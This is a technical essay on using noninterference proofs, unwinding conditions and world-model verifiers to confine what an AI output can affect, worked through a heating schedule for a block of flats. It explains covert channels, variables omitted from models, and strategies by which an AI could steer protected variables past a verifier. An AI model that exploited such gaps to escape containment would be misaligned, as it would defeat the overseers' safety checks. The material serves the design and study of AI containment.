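# Noninterference and information-flow properties as limits on what an AI output can affect

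## What it means to confine the effects of an AI output

Noninterference is a property of computer systems under which nothing one party does to a system changes what another party sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982, and researchers have since built programming languages, operating-system kernels and release policies around it. It was originally meant to stop a user with secret files from leaking information to a user without clearance. The same property also describes how people now want to confine the effects of an AI system's output. They would like a mathematical proof that the output affects what it should and leaves everything else as it would have been otherwise.

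An AI output is anything the AI hands over, such as a program, a message to a person, or a value like a thermostat setting. Its causal reach is the set of variables whose values would differ if the output were different. Designated variables are those the output is allowed to affect, and protected variables are those it must not affect. Can a proof guarantee that an AI output changes only the designated variables?

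For example, an AI might write a daily heating schedule for flat 1 in a block of flats. The schedule has 24 whole-number temperature settings, one for each hour, each between 16 and 23 °C. It may affect flat 1's electric heater and flat 1's temperature. It must not affect the temperature of flat 2 next door, or the controller that closes the building's fire doors. The tenant of flat 1 can read the schedule on a wall panel. The engineers' mathematical model of the building does not include its total electricity demand.

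There are 2^72 possible schedules, roughly 5 × 10^21, which is too many to test one by one. A proof can cover all of them at once by treating the schedule as an unknown. It has to compare what happens under different schedules, rather than look for changes over time under one schedule. Flat 2's temperature rises and falls all day whatever the AI writes, so the proof has to determine whether it would have risen or fallen differently under another schedule. A fire door that stays open all day is within the schedule's causal reach if a different schedule would have let it close.

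### The world model and what it leaves out

A proof about flat 2's temperature needs a description of the building. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this arrangement, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the AI, or its output, meets the specification relative to the world model. No output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it, so the verifier is a release point, the one place where influence may pass. Without a world model, one can still verify conditions on the output itself, such as "no setting exceeds 23 °C", but not conditions on outcomes.

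In the formal version, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set to allow for uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1, so the value depends on the world model as well as the policy. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

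The verifier's calculation uses only the model m, so it returns the same result for any two blocks of flats that the engineers describe with the same m, even if one has a main circuit breaker that trips when demand peaks and the other doesn't. A proof relative to a world model therefore establishes nothing about omitted variables, which exist in the world but not in the model. For example, when the schedule turns on flat 1's heater, the building draws more power, so the claim that the schedule affects "the designated variables and nothing else" is false even though the proof is correct. The omitted breaker is a worse problem because it can also falsify a conclusion about a variable that the model does contain. When demand peaks, the breaker trips, flat 2's heater goes off and flat 2 gets cold.

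Dalrymple and colleagues consider this. In their definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and overestimate them where feasible. They add that the model need not be complete, so someone must determine which effects are relevant. For example, whether electricity demand is relevant to flat 2's temperature depends on whether there is a breaker in the basement. The verifier has no access to the basement, so the people who build the model have to find out.

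Several of their proposals reduce the problem. One is to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that gives about 97.6% for a day but less than 0.02% for a year, which is too weak to be useful. The value of ε is also a judgement about the world, not something a proof supplies. Another proposal is to compare sensor readings with the model's predictions while the system runs, and to switch to a backup controller when they disagree. Such a monitor would detect flat 2 cooling after the breaker tripped, but not the rise in demand, which nobody measures. At the far end of their scale there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. The 23 °C limit meets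 that requirement, but a claim about flat 2's temperature cannot, since in some possible world the two heaters share a wire.

Sceptics object that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, that a model at least makes them explicit, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. The first two points seem right, but the third is weaker, because an AI that exploits a variable missing from the verifier's model needs to understand only one course of events, whereas the model has to cover all of them.

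Confinement has a clear advantage as a specification because it requires no definition of harm. One can prove that the schedule does not affect flat 2 without deciding what temperature is good for that flat. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm in an appendix and admit that implementing it in a complex world model would be a challenge. However, confinement does not restrict the values of the designated variables, so a confined schedule can still keep flat 1 at 16 °C on the coldest night of the year.

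David Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aimed to show verifiers working as "gatekeepers" for powerful AI. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, its present director, Nora Ammann, put that aim aside because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and moved £18 million from training models to building proof tools. The programme runs until the end of 2027, with cybersecurity as its first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, and a cancelled second round on physical systems.

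### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of confining a program predates noninterference. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data and wants to be sure that none of the data reaches the service's owner. Lampson separated this from the question of whether the service does its job properly. A service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, while a leak generally leaves none. Similarly, in the heating case, a tenant would notice a cold flat but would be unlikely to connect a heating schedule with a fire door.

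In Lampson's most obvious examples of leaks, the service writes a file for its owner to collect or sends a message. It can also encode data in the bill, a copy of which the owner must receive. It can hold a file open or closed, so that another program learns one bit by checking whether the file is locked. Or it can vary how much it computes and reads from disk, so that a program running alongside can detect the signal in the machine's speed. This last channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but a suitable code will get the data through as long as the service has some effect on performance. Lampson called such paths covert channels. They are early examples of side channels, which are paths of influence through something that a model of the system leaves out, such as timing, heat or power draw.

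Forbidding the service to call any other program would confine it but make it nearly useless. Lampson's more practical rule, masking, requires that the caller determine everything the confined program feeds into the bill and the covert channels. For instance, a customer can calculate the bill from a published price list, and the service can accept that amount or refuse the job.

In the example of the flats, masking can stop the AI from influencing the schedule's timing or length, by requiring the schedule to arrive at exactly midnight and contain exactly twenty-four entries. The entries themselves cannot be fixed in advance, because choosing them is the AI's task. That channel has to stay open, so we can only limit what the settings affect once they arrive. Lampson also mentioned a less demanding option for covert channels, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

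Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his list only as the full range of channels he had thought of. The engineers who forgot the breaker also can't be sure they have found every channel.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Lampson's customer wants to stop data from getting out, while the building's owner wants to stop influence from getting in. Computer security treats these as two directions of one property. Confidentiality means that secrets must not reach public outputs, and integrity means that untrusted inputs must not reach trusted state. The schedule violates confidentiality if it shows when the tenant is away, and integrity if it shifts flat 2's temperature. The question about AI outputs concerns integrity, with the output as the untrusted source and the protected variables as the trusted state.

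MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gave integrity its own rules. Biba used the example of a database of transport routes that many programs may read but almost none may alter. A single secrecy level cannot express that combination. Biba also distinguished direct threats from indirect ones, comparing them to an assault with a knife and poison hidden in food. Ordinary access control blocks the direct threat, because the AI has no permission to write to the fire-door controller. The schedule could still be an indirect threat, because other programs read it and act on its contents.

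Guarding against indirect threats requires knowing where data came from and what has handled it since. One of Biba's policies tracks this with labels that record how far to trust each program and data object. A program that reads data less trusted than itself drops to the level of that data, and a program may write only to data whose level is no higher than its own. If information passes along a chain in which each program reads one object and writes the next, each object's level is therefore no higher than that of the object before it, and the last object can never have a higher level than the first. If the schedule is labeled "low" and the fire-door controller "high", no chain of reads and writes can carry information from the schedule to the controller. The theorem covers only reads and writes that the system checks, so it does not cover physical events such as a tripping breaker.

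Biba admitted that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". The program that runs flat 1's heater drops to "low" when it reads the schedule, and from then on it cannot write to the fire-door controller, even when a smoke alarm sounds. The natural fix is to use separate programs for the heater and the doors, and run them on a kernel that keeps them apart. One such kernel is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Proofcraft (2026) reported in August that it had proved confidentiality for seL4 on the AArch64 processor architecture, after proving integrity there in 2025. Both proofs rest on a published list of assumptions.

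The two directions are not perfectly symmetric. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* note that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. We can therefore keep an AI from leaking the tenant's diary by never showing it the diary, but withholding information does not limit its influence in the same way. An AI that knows nothing about the building can still write a schedule that trips the breaker, even if only by accident.

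### Values, programs and messages

The methods that follow from these ideas cover some of the three kinds of output better than others, and a value is the easiest to cover. The heating schedule does nothing until a program reads it, and engineers wrote that program and can analyse it in advance. One proof about the receiving system then holds for all 2^72 schedules, whether the AI that chose the schedule was competent or malicious.

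Suppose instead that the AI writes the code that runs the heater. The output can now read sensors, use memory and call other programs, so a verifier must either examine each new program or rely on a kernel to contain it. Examining programs has become far more practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation, in about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 more lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of what the processor's instructions do. These lines belong to the trusted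 base, which is everything that a proof does not check but that must be correct for the proof to hold of the real system. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated there as proofs grow. A description of instructions is also a world model, of a processor rather than a building, and it ordinarily omits the heat that the chip gives off.

When an output is a message, the system that receives it is a person, and nobody has a formal description of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against every one. Suppose the tenant reads on the panel that the heating drops to 16 °C at ten in the evening, and props the fire door open to let in warm air from the corridor. If the set includes that reaction, the proof that the schedule cannot affect the fire doors fails. If the set omits it, the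 proof succeeds, but it assumes the tenant won't react that way. Because the schedule is both a value sent to the heater and a message to the tenant, a proof that covers only the heater is incomplete.

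## The Goguen–Meseguer definition and how it is proved

A proof that the schedule cannot affect a fire door needs an exact definition of "affect". Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it by what users see. They define a security policy as a set of statements that one group of users must not interfere with another. The policy is separate from the model of the system, so one can check several designs against the same policy. Information-flow techniques at the time started with everything that might influence something else, which left analysts to examine many cases that could never occur. Goguen and Meseguer's definition refers only to commands, states and outputs, so it applies to a heating controller as well as to a military computer. They pointed out that it also covers systems with no computer.

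### The machine and the purge function

Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) restated the definition in a notation that later work on verified kernels still uses. The system is a machine that changes state as actions arrive. In this example, the machine is the controller for the block of flats, simplified to what the example needs.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the building's controller |
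|---|---|---|
| S, s₀ | the possible states, and the initial state | the waiting commands, both heaters' settings and the position of one fire door; at first no commands are waiting and the door is open |
| A | the actions | submit a schedule; set flat 2's heater; close the door; look at the door; tick |
| O | the outputs | for example, "open" or "closed" |
| step(s, a) | the state that follows when action a arrives in state s | after "submit", more commands are waiting |
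| output(s, a) | the result that action a returns in state s | "look" returns the door's position |
| D | the security domains, or parties | the AI, flat 2, the fire door, the clock |
| dom(a) | the domain that performs action a | dom(look) is the fire door |
| u ↝ v | domain u may interfere with domain v | clock ↝ fire door |

The fire-door domain includes the alarm system that operates the door. Setting flat 2's heater returns the setting now in force, so flat 2 also has something to observe. The clock is there because something has to carry out the waiting commands as time passes. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication*, gave the scheduler of an aircraft operating system the same role: it may influence every other domain, and none may influence it. The policy for the building is that the clock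 may interfere with everyone, and each other domain only with itself. (Policies in which influence must pass through an intermediary need a different purge function from the one below.)

Write α for a sequence of actions and run(s, α) for the state the machine reaches from s after performing them in order. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action whose domain may not interfere with v, and keeps the rest in their original order. If α is "submit, set, close, tick", then purge(α, fire door) is "close, tick". The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

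output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

The left side is the output a domain sees when it performs a after the machine has run all of α, and the right side is the output it sees when the forbidden actions are first removed from α. Rushby describes the final action as an experiment by which a domain tries to learn what happened earlier. If the domain cannot distinguish the two runs by any such experiment, the removed actions had no effect that it can detect. Letting the domain also see the outputs of its earlier actions gives an equivalent definition.

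*Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how noninterference can fail. An operating system numbers new threads (separate strands of computation) in order. One program starts a thread and receives the number 3, a second program starts one and receives 4, and the first program starts another and receives 5. Purging the second program's action changes the last number to 4. The first program has therefore learned that the second was active, although neither wrote anything the other could read.

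Purging compares a schedule with no schedule, whereas causal reach compares one schedule with another. The second comparison follows from the first because two sequences that differ only in the AI's actions become identical when purged for the fire door, so in a secure machine the door gives the same output after both. To protect confidentiality, one purges the actions of whoever holds the secret. To protect the integrity of the fire door, one purges the AI's actions.

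### The unwinding theorem

There are infinitely many sequences α, so nobody can check the equation run by run. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer suggested induction over the system's commands and left the details for later. Their 1984 paper, *Unwinding and Inference Control*, gave an "unwinding theorem", which provides a simple condition that is necessary and sufficient for multilevel security. Multilevel security is the military arrangement in which information may flow only from lower clearances to higher ones. Rushby's version replaces the requirement on whole runs with three conditions on single steps.

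The conditions depend on what each domain can see of the state. For each domain u, whoever writes the proof chooses an equivalence relation on states, which amounts to deciding when two states "look the same to u". The conditions must then hold for all states s and t, every action a and every domain u:

- Output consistency: if s and t look the same to dom(a), then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- Step consistency: if s and t look the same to u, then step(s, a) and step(t, a) look the same to u.
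- Local respect: if dom(a) may not interfere with u, then s and step(s, a) look the same to u.

Local respect is needed even when step consistency holds. Suppose the AI had an action that forces the fire door open. If the AI performs it in two states that look the same to the door, the resulting states also look the same, with the door open in both. The action therefore satisfies step consistency, and only local respect rules it out. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found this gap in Komodo, a system that protects programs from a hostile operating system. Komodo's integrity specification amounted to step consistency without local respect. It prohibited the operating system from overwriting a protected program's memory with data the program could not see, but allowed it to overwrite that memory with zeros.

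To prove the theorem, we run two copies of the machine, one on the full sequence α and the other on purge(α, u). We show by induction on the length of α that if the copies start in states that look the same to u, they also finish in states that look the same to u.

If α is empty, neither copy does anything, so the claim is true. Suppose the claim holds for every sequence of n actions, from any two starting states that look the same to u. Take a sequence of n + 1 actions whose first action is a, with the full copy in state s and the purged copy in state t.

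If dom(a) may interfere with u, the purge keeps a, and both copies perform it. By step consistency, step(s, a) and step(t, a) look the same to u. The induction hypothesis covers the remaining n actions.

If dom(a) may not interfere with u, the purge deletes a. The full copy moves to step(s, a) while the purged copy stays at t. By local respect, step(s, a) looks the same to u as s does. Since s looks the same to u as t, so does step(s, a). Again n actions remain, so the induction hypothesis applies.

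In the last step of the proof, both copies start in s₀ and domain u makes the final observation. The two end states look the same to u, so by output consistency the observation returns the same result in both, as the definition of security requires. The induction has to cover every pair of starting states that look alike to u, because the copies soon differ in ways that u cannot see. For example, after one schedule the full copy holds heater commands that the purged copy never received.

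The building's controller has five kinds of action and four domains. The proof covers every possible run with 37 checks: 5 of output consistency, 20 of step consistency and 12 of local respect.

### One queue or several

Suppose first that the controller keeps all waiting commands in a single queue. The AI's schedule always has 24 entries, but the controller turns it into one command for the first hour and one for each later change of setting. A schedule that stays at 20 °C all day therefore produces one command, and one that changes every hour produces 24. These commands program the heater's timer, so the controller sends them as soon as it can. At each one-second tick, it takes the command from the front of the queue and carries it out.

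The AI submits a schedule that changes every hour. The smoke alarm goes off, the alarm system sends a command to close the fire door, the clock ticks once, and the alarm system checks the door. The door is still open because that tick ran the first heater command, and it won't close until the 25th tick. In the purged run, "close, tick", the door closes on the first tick. The outputs differ, so the machine is insecure.

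Which of the three conditions fails depends on which states are treated as equivalent for the fire door. If two states are equivalent whenever the door is in the same position, output consistency holds because "look" returns the position, and local respect holds because submitting a schedule lengthens the queue without moving the door. Step consistency fails at the tick. For example, the close command could be alone in the queue in one state and behind a heater command in another. The door is open in both, so the states are equivalent, but after one tick it is closed in the first and open in the second.

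Including the whole queue in the fire door's view does not repair the proof. The tick then passes, since identical queues have identical front commands, but local respect fails, because submitting a schedule changes the queue. Including only the number of commands ahead of each waiting door command also fails. When no door command is waiting, an empty queue and a queue of 24 heater commands look the same, but the next close command goes to the front of the first queue and to 25th place in the second.

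No other choice will work either, because meeting all three conditions would prove the machine secure, and we have just seen a run in which it is not. Rushby also proved the converse, that for every secure machine some choice meets all three conditions. One such choice treats two states as the same for u when no future sequence of actions could lead u to see different outputs. When a check fails, either influence is getting through or the view is badly chosen, and the failing action usually helps to show which. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues found choosing the views the most time-consuming part of their proofs. Their tool, Nickel, gives the conditions to an automatic solver, which returns a counterexample when a condition fails.

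Now flat 1's heater, flat 2's heater and the fire door each have their own queue, and at every tick the system carries out the command at the front of each queue. Two states are equivalent for the fire door if its position and queue are the same in both.

Output consistency holds as before. For step consistency, suppose two states are equivalent for the door. Submitting a schedule or setting flat 2's heater affects neither the door nor its queue. A close command goes to the end of the door's queue, which is the same in both states. A tick removes the same front command from both and moves the door in the same way, or does nothing in both if the queue is empty. Reading the door's state changes nothing. Local respect holds because the AI's commands go only into flat 1's queue and flat 2's commands go only into flat 2's queue. The clock doesn't need this check because it is allowed to interfere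 with the door. The same argument works for flat 2, using its heater setting and queue, and for the AI, using flat 1's heater setting and queue. The clock has no observations, so all states are equivalent for it. By the theorem, no sequence of schedules can change what the alarm system reads from the door.

The result depends on details that a programmer might change for efficiency. If the controller carried out only one command per tick, taking the queues in turn and skipping empty ones, a waiting heater command could delay the fire door again. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues measured the same effect in an operating system that shared processor time equally among running programs. When a background program repeatedly started and killed 30 others, the gaps between another program's turns changed in a visible pattern. Under their own kernel's scheduler, which gives out a fixed number of time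 slots, the gaps stayed constant. Too many heater commands could also use up memory that the door's queue needs, so each queue should have its own fixed allowance. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* treats separate computers as the ideal that shared ones have to imitate, because separate computers have no shared resources through which to interact.

Aircraft designers have faced the same problem with real queues. NASA (1998) adapted this kind of model to keep applications on a shared flight computer from disturbing one another, for safety rather than secrecy. ARINC 653, the industry standard for such systems, puts applications in separate partitions that exchange messages through queues. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017), Zhao and colleagues wrote a specification that followed the standard exactly and tried to prove the unwinding conditions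 for it. The attempt exposed covert channels, which they then confirmed in two open-source kernels. One channel arises because the standard does not allow the system to lose a message. When the receiver's queue is full, the part of the kernel that carries messages cannot deliver them. A receiver that stops reading can therefore influence that part of the kernel, although the policy permits influence only in the other direction.

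Zhao and colleagues considered three known remedies: unlimited queues, making the sender wait, and letting messages be lost. Unlimited queues would let one application exhaust the memory, and their model did not allow waiting, so they chose loss. This is worrying in a building, because the lost message might be the command to close the fire door. Separate queues help, since only the door's own commands can then fill its queue. But a controller that discarded every close command would still satisfy noninterference, because the door would never move and the AI could not influence it, so someone has to prove separately that the door closes when it should.

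### What access control leaves out

Access control decides only which operations each party may perform, so it can miss what Biba called an indirect threat. With the single queue, the AI performs only permitted operations, but the door still closes 24 seconds late because of what the controller does afterwards.

The University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *Policies and Channels* give a case that needs no queue. A process with high clearance and one with low clearance agree on a file name. To send a 0, the high process creates the file. The low process then tries to create the file, write 37 to it and read it back, and it sees 0. To send a 1, the high process does nothing, and the low process sees 37. The access rules block nothing because the high process never writes anything that the low process may read, but a bit still passes each time. A purge exposes the channel because deleting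 the high process's action changes what the low process reads.

Rushby had two objections to defining security by access control. Such a definition describes a mechanism, so it gives no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate. It also permits readings that follow the letter of the rules but defeat their purpose. The best-known set of rules, the Bell–La Padula model, lets a user observe only data at or below the user's own clearance and alter only data at or above it, but does not define "observe" or "alter". Someone could swap the two words' meanings and still comply. Rushby supplied the missing definitions. An action may change only storage locations that its domain may alter. Its result, and the new value of anything it changes, may depend only on locations that its domain may observe. If, in addition, v may observe everything that u may whenever u ↝ v, and u ↝ v whenever u may alter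 a location that v may observe, then the three unwinding conditions hold and the machine is secure.

These access-control conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the building's controller shows. To carry out commands, the clock has to observe every queue, including the one that the AI alters. Rushby's conditions then require AI ↝ clock, which the policy forbids, so they reject both the single-queue controller and the one with separate queues. The unwinding theorem accepts the separate queues because its conditions depend on what the tick does with each one. An engineer could satisfy both tests by giving each queue its own clock. In practice, the more serious danger is an access-control proof that succeeds but leaves some forbidden flows possible. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues had earlier proved that another of their kernels kept programs out of each other's memory, but that proof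 did not rule out covert channels through the kernel's system calls.

### For every sequence of actions

Because the definition applies to every sequence α and every action a, one proof covers every schedule, whatever the AI's aims or ability. The checks for the separate queues used only the fact that the AI's commands go into flat 1's queue, which is true however many schedules the AI submits and whenever it submits them. An AI that had spent a year studying the controller's code for a way to hold the fire door open would still have to submit some sequence of actions, and the theorem covers that sequence.

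The definition also covers conspiracies, in which several users work together. Goguen and Meseguer complained that some earlier models failed to handle these. The purge deletes the actions of all the forbidden domains at once, so the AI and the tenant of flat 2 cannot delay the fire door by cooperating. If the AI writes a program instead of a schedule, each call the program makes to the controller is an action in the AI's domain. Whatever loops and conditions the program contains, it can only produce sequences of such calls. The proof therefore concerns only the controller, and nobody needs to examine the program, provided the program has no other way to act.

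The machine, by contrast, is fixed, so the theorem holds for this controller with this list of actions and this policy. Goguen and Meseguer described four stages of work: finding out what a community needs, stating those needs formally, modeling the system, and verifying the model. Only the last is purely mathematical. The machine is also deterministic and performs one action at a time. Nickel has the same restrictions, and its developers say it provides no guarantees for systems that do several things at once.

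The definition also keeps everyone else's permitted actions the same in the two runs it compares. Suppose the tenant of flat 1 mentions the new schedule to the neighbour in flat 2, who then turns up the heating there. The neighbour's action appears in both the full run and the purged one, as if it would have happened anyway. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users can learn things outside the system and did not try to describe how. So the proof can be correct even though what the AI wrote led to a change in flat 2's heater setting.

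## When noninterference means no causal effect

Noninterference compares two runs that differ only in one party's actions. A scientist testing a drug makes a similar comparison between two groups of mice treated alike except for the drug. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved that a system has interference from one party to another exactly when the first party's inputs have a causal effect on the second's outputs, with all other inputs held fixed. They wanted to find out how Google used information about visitors to choose advertisements, but they had no access to Google's code. The theorem allowed them to use the statistics of ordinary experiments instead.

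### From a machine to a set of equations

The theorem uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causes. A structural equation model has an equation for each variable determined within the model and a probability distribution for each variable determined outside it. The right side of each equation determines the left, as in an assignment in a program. Intervening on a variable X means replacing its equation with X := x and leaving the other equations unchanged. X has an effect on Y given Z := z if, for some values x₁ and x₂, setting X to x₁ gives Y a different distribution than setting X to x₂, with Z set to z in both cases.

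The building's controller becomes such a model once we name its variables at each time t. In Tschantz and colleagues' version of the machine, every party supplies a possibly empty input at every step, and the outputs depend on the current state.

| Variable | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | initial state | S₀ := s₀ |
| Sₜ₊₁ | next state | step(Sₜ, Xₜ, Zₜ), which may involve chance |
| Yₜ | what the fire door's alarm system sees | the door's part of the output in state Sₜ |
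| Xₜ₊₁ | the AI's next input | some function of the parties' own circumstances and all outputs so far |
| Zₜ₊₁ | everyone else's next inputs | another function of the same things |

The theorem states that the AI interferes with the fire door if and only if, for some sequence z of the other parties' inputs, the sequence of X's has an effect on the sequence of Y's given Z := z. The main step of the proof is to set X and Z to fixed sequences, which deletes the last two equations, the only ones that describe how the parties behave. The remaining equations describe the machine, so Y has exactly the distribution that the machine produces on those inputs. Any two input sequences that demonstrate interference therefore also demonstrate an effect, and vice versa.

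For example, suppose the controller has a single queue and z contains one command to close the door, sent just after the schedule arrives. The door closes at the second tick under a constant schedule and at the 25th under one that changes every hour, so the schedule affects the door's position at the tenth tick. With separate queues, the schedule has no such effect for any z.

The equivalence covers only the variables in these equations, which are the machine's inputs, states and outputs, so it does not cover flat 2's temperature or any effect that passes through the omitted circuit breaker. Like the purge, the intervention excludes other people's reactions, because it deletes the equation for Z, through which the neighbour in flat 2 could respond to earlier outputs.

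### Why testing cannot establish confinement

The building's owner might prefer to test the real controller instead of working through the equations. Tschantz and colleagues considered an analyst who can choose inputs and observe outputs, but cannot look inside the system or reset it to its initial state. They proved that any such black-box analysis that ever reports interference is unsound, meaning that the report can be wrong. An analysis that ever reports noninterference is also unsound, as long as the first party has at least two possible inputs and the second at least two possible outputs. Both results hold even if the analyst observes every input and output.

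To prove the first theorem, suppose an analysis reports interference based on a year of observations of the controller. Now suppose the controller is replaced with a recording that plays back the same year of outputs regardless of its inputs. Given the same data, the analysis returns the same result, which is false for the recording.

For the second theorem, suppose the analysis reports noninterference after a year in which the first scheduled setting was 20 °C. Now suppose the controller is replaced with one that behaves identically when the first setting is 20 °C but ignores all commands to close the fire door when it is anything else. The data and the verdict are again unchanged, but the verdict is false. The analyst cannot return to the first day to test a different setting, such as 17 °C.

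Being able to reset a deterministic controller to the same state would let an analyst prove interference by finding two runs that differ only in the schedule but leave the door in different positions. Proving noninterference this way would require trying all 2^72 schedules. The problem is worse if the AI writes a program instead of a schedule and the owner tests it as a black box, because the program may contain a branch that the tests never reach.

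Someone who can read the code can rule out both the recording and the trick controller. They can also use the code to check the unwinding conditions for each kind of action in every state. A theory of how a system operates is a world model, and Tschantz and colleagues concluded that showing noninterference scientifically would require building such a theory and then proving noninterference within it.

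### What experiments can show

Experiments can still provide evidence of interference. In one study, Tschantz and colleagues started ten fresh web browsers and randomly chose five to visit websites about cars. All ten then collected the advertisements that Google placed on a newspaper's page. The researchers calculated the difference between the two groups' counts of car-related advertisements, then did the same for all 252 ways of dividing the ten browsers into two groups of five. If visiting the car sites had no effect, the real division would be no more likely than any other to show a large difference. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one, so it can be no lower than 1/252, or about 0.4%. In 18 of 20 repetitions of the experiment, the p-value was below the usual threshold of 5%.

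This method, a permutation test, does not require the browsers to be independent of one another, which matters because they weren't. In one run, browsers working alone saw 37 different advertisements in total, whereas browsers working beside seven others saw 25. The more common chi-squared test assumes independence, and it found a significant difference in all 20 repetitions. But when the researchers repeated the study with no browser visiting the car sites, it still found a difference 12 times, while each of the permutation tests did so once.

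Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence. The researchers first tested the Fox News site, which also used Google's advertising, and found no effect there. In another experiment, Google took about 30 hours of browsing to infer a simulated visitor's gender, so a one-day test would have missed it. Google could also have treated visitors differently if it suspected they were automated.

The owner could run a similar experiment by choosing at random which days get schedules with heavy morning heating and recording flat 2's temperature. If heavy morning heating trips the breaker, flat 2 will be colder on those days. The experiment can reveal this even if the model used in the proof leaves out the breaker, because the experiment includes every physical path. But it tests only some schedules, and the proof covers them all, so it makes sense to do both and to treat any effect the experiment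 finds as a fault in the model.

### Effects hidden by chance

The theorem defines an effect as a change in distribution, which differs slightly from a change in value. Suppose the controller staggers the morning start of flat 2's heater. It sets a bit X to 1 if the first setting in flat 1's schedule is odd and to 0 if it is even. It then tosses a fair coin C, with value 0 or 1, and computes Y = X xor C, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. The heater starts at 6:00 if Y is 0 and at 6:10 if Y is 1.

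If we set X to 0, Y equals C and is 1 with probability one half. If we set X to 1, Y is the opposite of C and is still 1 with probability one half. So X has no effect on Y in the theorem's sense. Yet on any particular morning, whatever the coin shows, the other value of X would have changed the heater's starting time. Y is therefore within the schedule's causal reach, which concerns Y's value rather than its probability. This difference disappears if we treat the coin as an input and hold it fixed, because Y then changes whenever X does.

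For many purposes, only the distribution matters. The tenant in flat 2 is no worse off under one schedule than another, because none makes a late start there more likely. Probabilistic noninterference requires that two input sequences differing only in the first party's inputs give the second party's outputs the same distribution. This must be the joint distribution of all the protected variables. Suppose the same coin also determines whether the stairwell heater starts at 6:00 or 6:10. The two heaters always start together if the schedule's first setting is even and never do if it is odd, although each heater on its own is still equally likely to start at either time. If starting together trips the breaker, the schedule determines whether the breaker trips. A verifier that checked the protected variables one at a time would miss this effect.

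When the probabilities are unknown, for example because the outcome depends on which of two processors finishes first, researchers often ask only what is possible. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* describe David Sutherland's condition, nondeducibility, under which nothing the second party sees rules out any input by the first. Nondeducibility has two weaknesses as a test of confinement. First, it ignores probability. If the coin shows 0 on 99% of mornings, the schedule determines flat 2's starting time almost completely, but every value of X remains possible whatever flat 2 observes. Second, it is symmetric, since whenever one quantity carries information about another, the reverse is also true, while causation usually goes one way. If the schedule and flat 2's heating both follow the weather, each carries information about the other even though neither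 affects the other.

### An AI that sees the coin

Now suppose the wall panel shows C before the AI writes the schedule. The AI can then make flat 2's heater start late every morning by choosing X = 1 xor C, so that Y = 1 xor C xor C = 1. Nondeducibility still holds, because flat 2 observes the same late start whether X was 0 or 1. Tschantz and colleagues' probabilistic noninterference also holds, because it compares fixed sequences of inputs, and every fixed sequence still makes Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. But fixing X removes the rule X = 1 xor C, through which the AI controls the heater.

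Wittbold and Johnson discovered this problem in 1990 with a program that encrypts a bit by xoring it with a coin, but first shows the coin to the user who holds the secret. That user can then choose inputs that make any message appear in the public output. Their solution, nondeducibility on strategies, protects the user's strategy, which is a rule that determines each input from what the user has seen so far. In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong turned this idea into a definition for programs with input and output. A program satisfies their version of probabilistic noninterference if changing the secret strategy never changes the probability of any sequence of public events. With a fair coin, Wittbold and Johnson's program fails this test, but it passes if the line that shows the coin to the user is removed.

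The conditions give different verdicts on the three versions of the heater example:

| Y = X xor C | Nondeducibility | Same distribution for every fixed input sequence | Same distribution for every strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, hidden from the AI | holds | holds | holds |
| Coin shows 0 on 99% of mornings, hidden from the AI | holds | fails | fails |
| Fair coin, shown to the AI first | holds | holds | fails |

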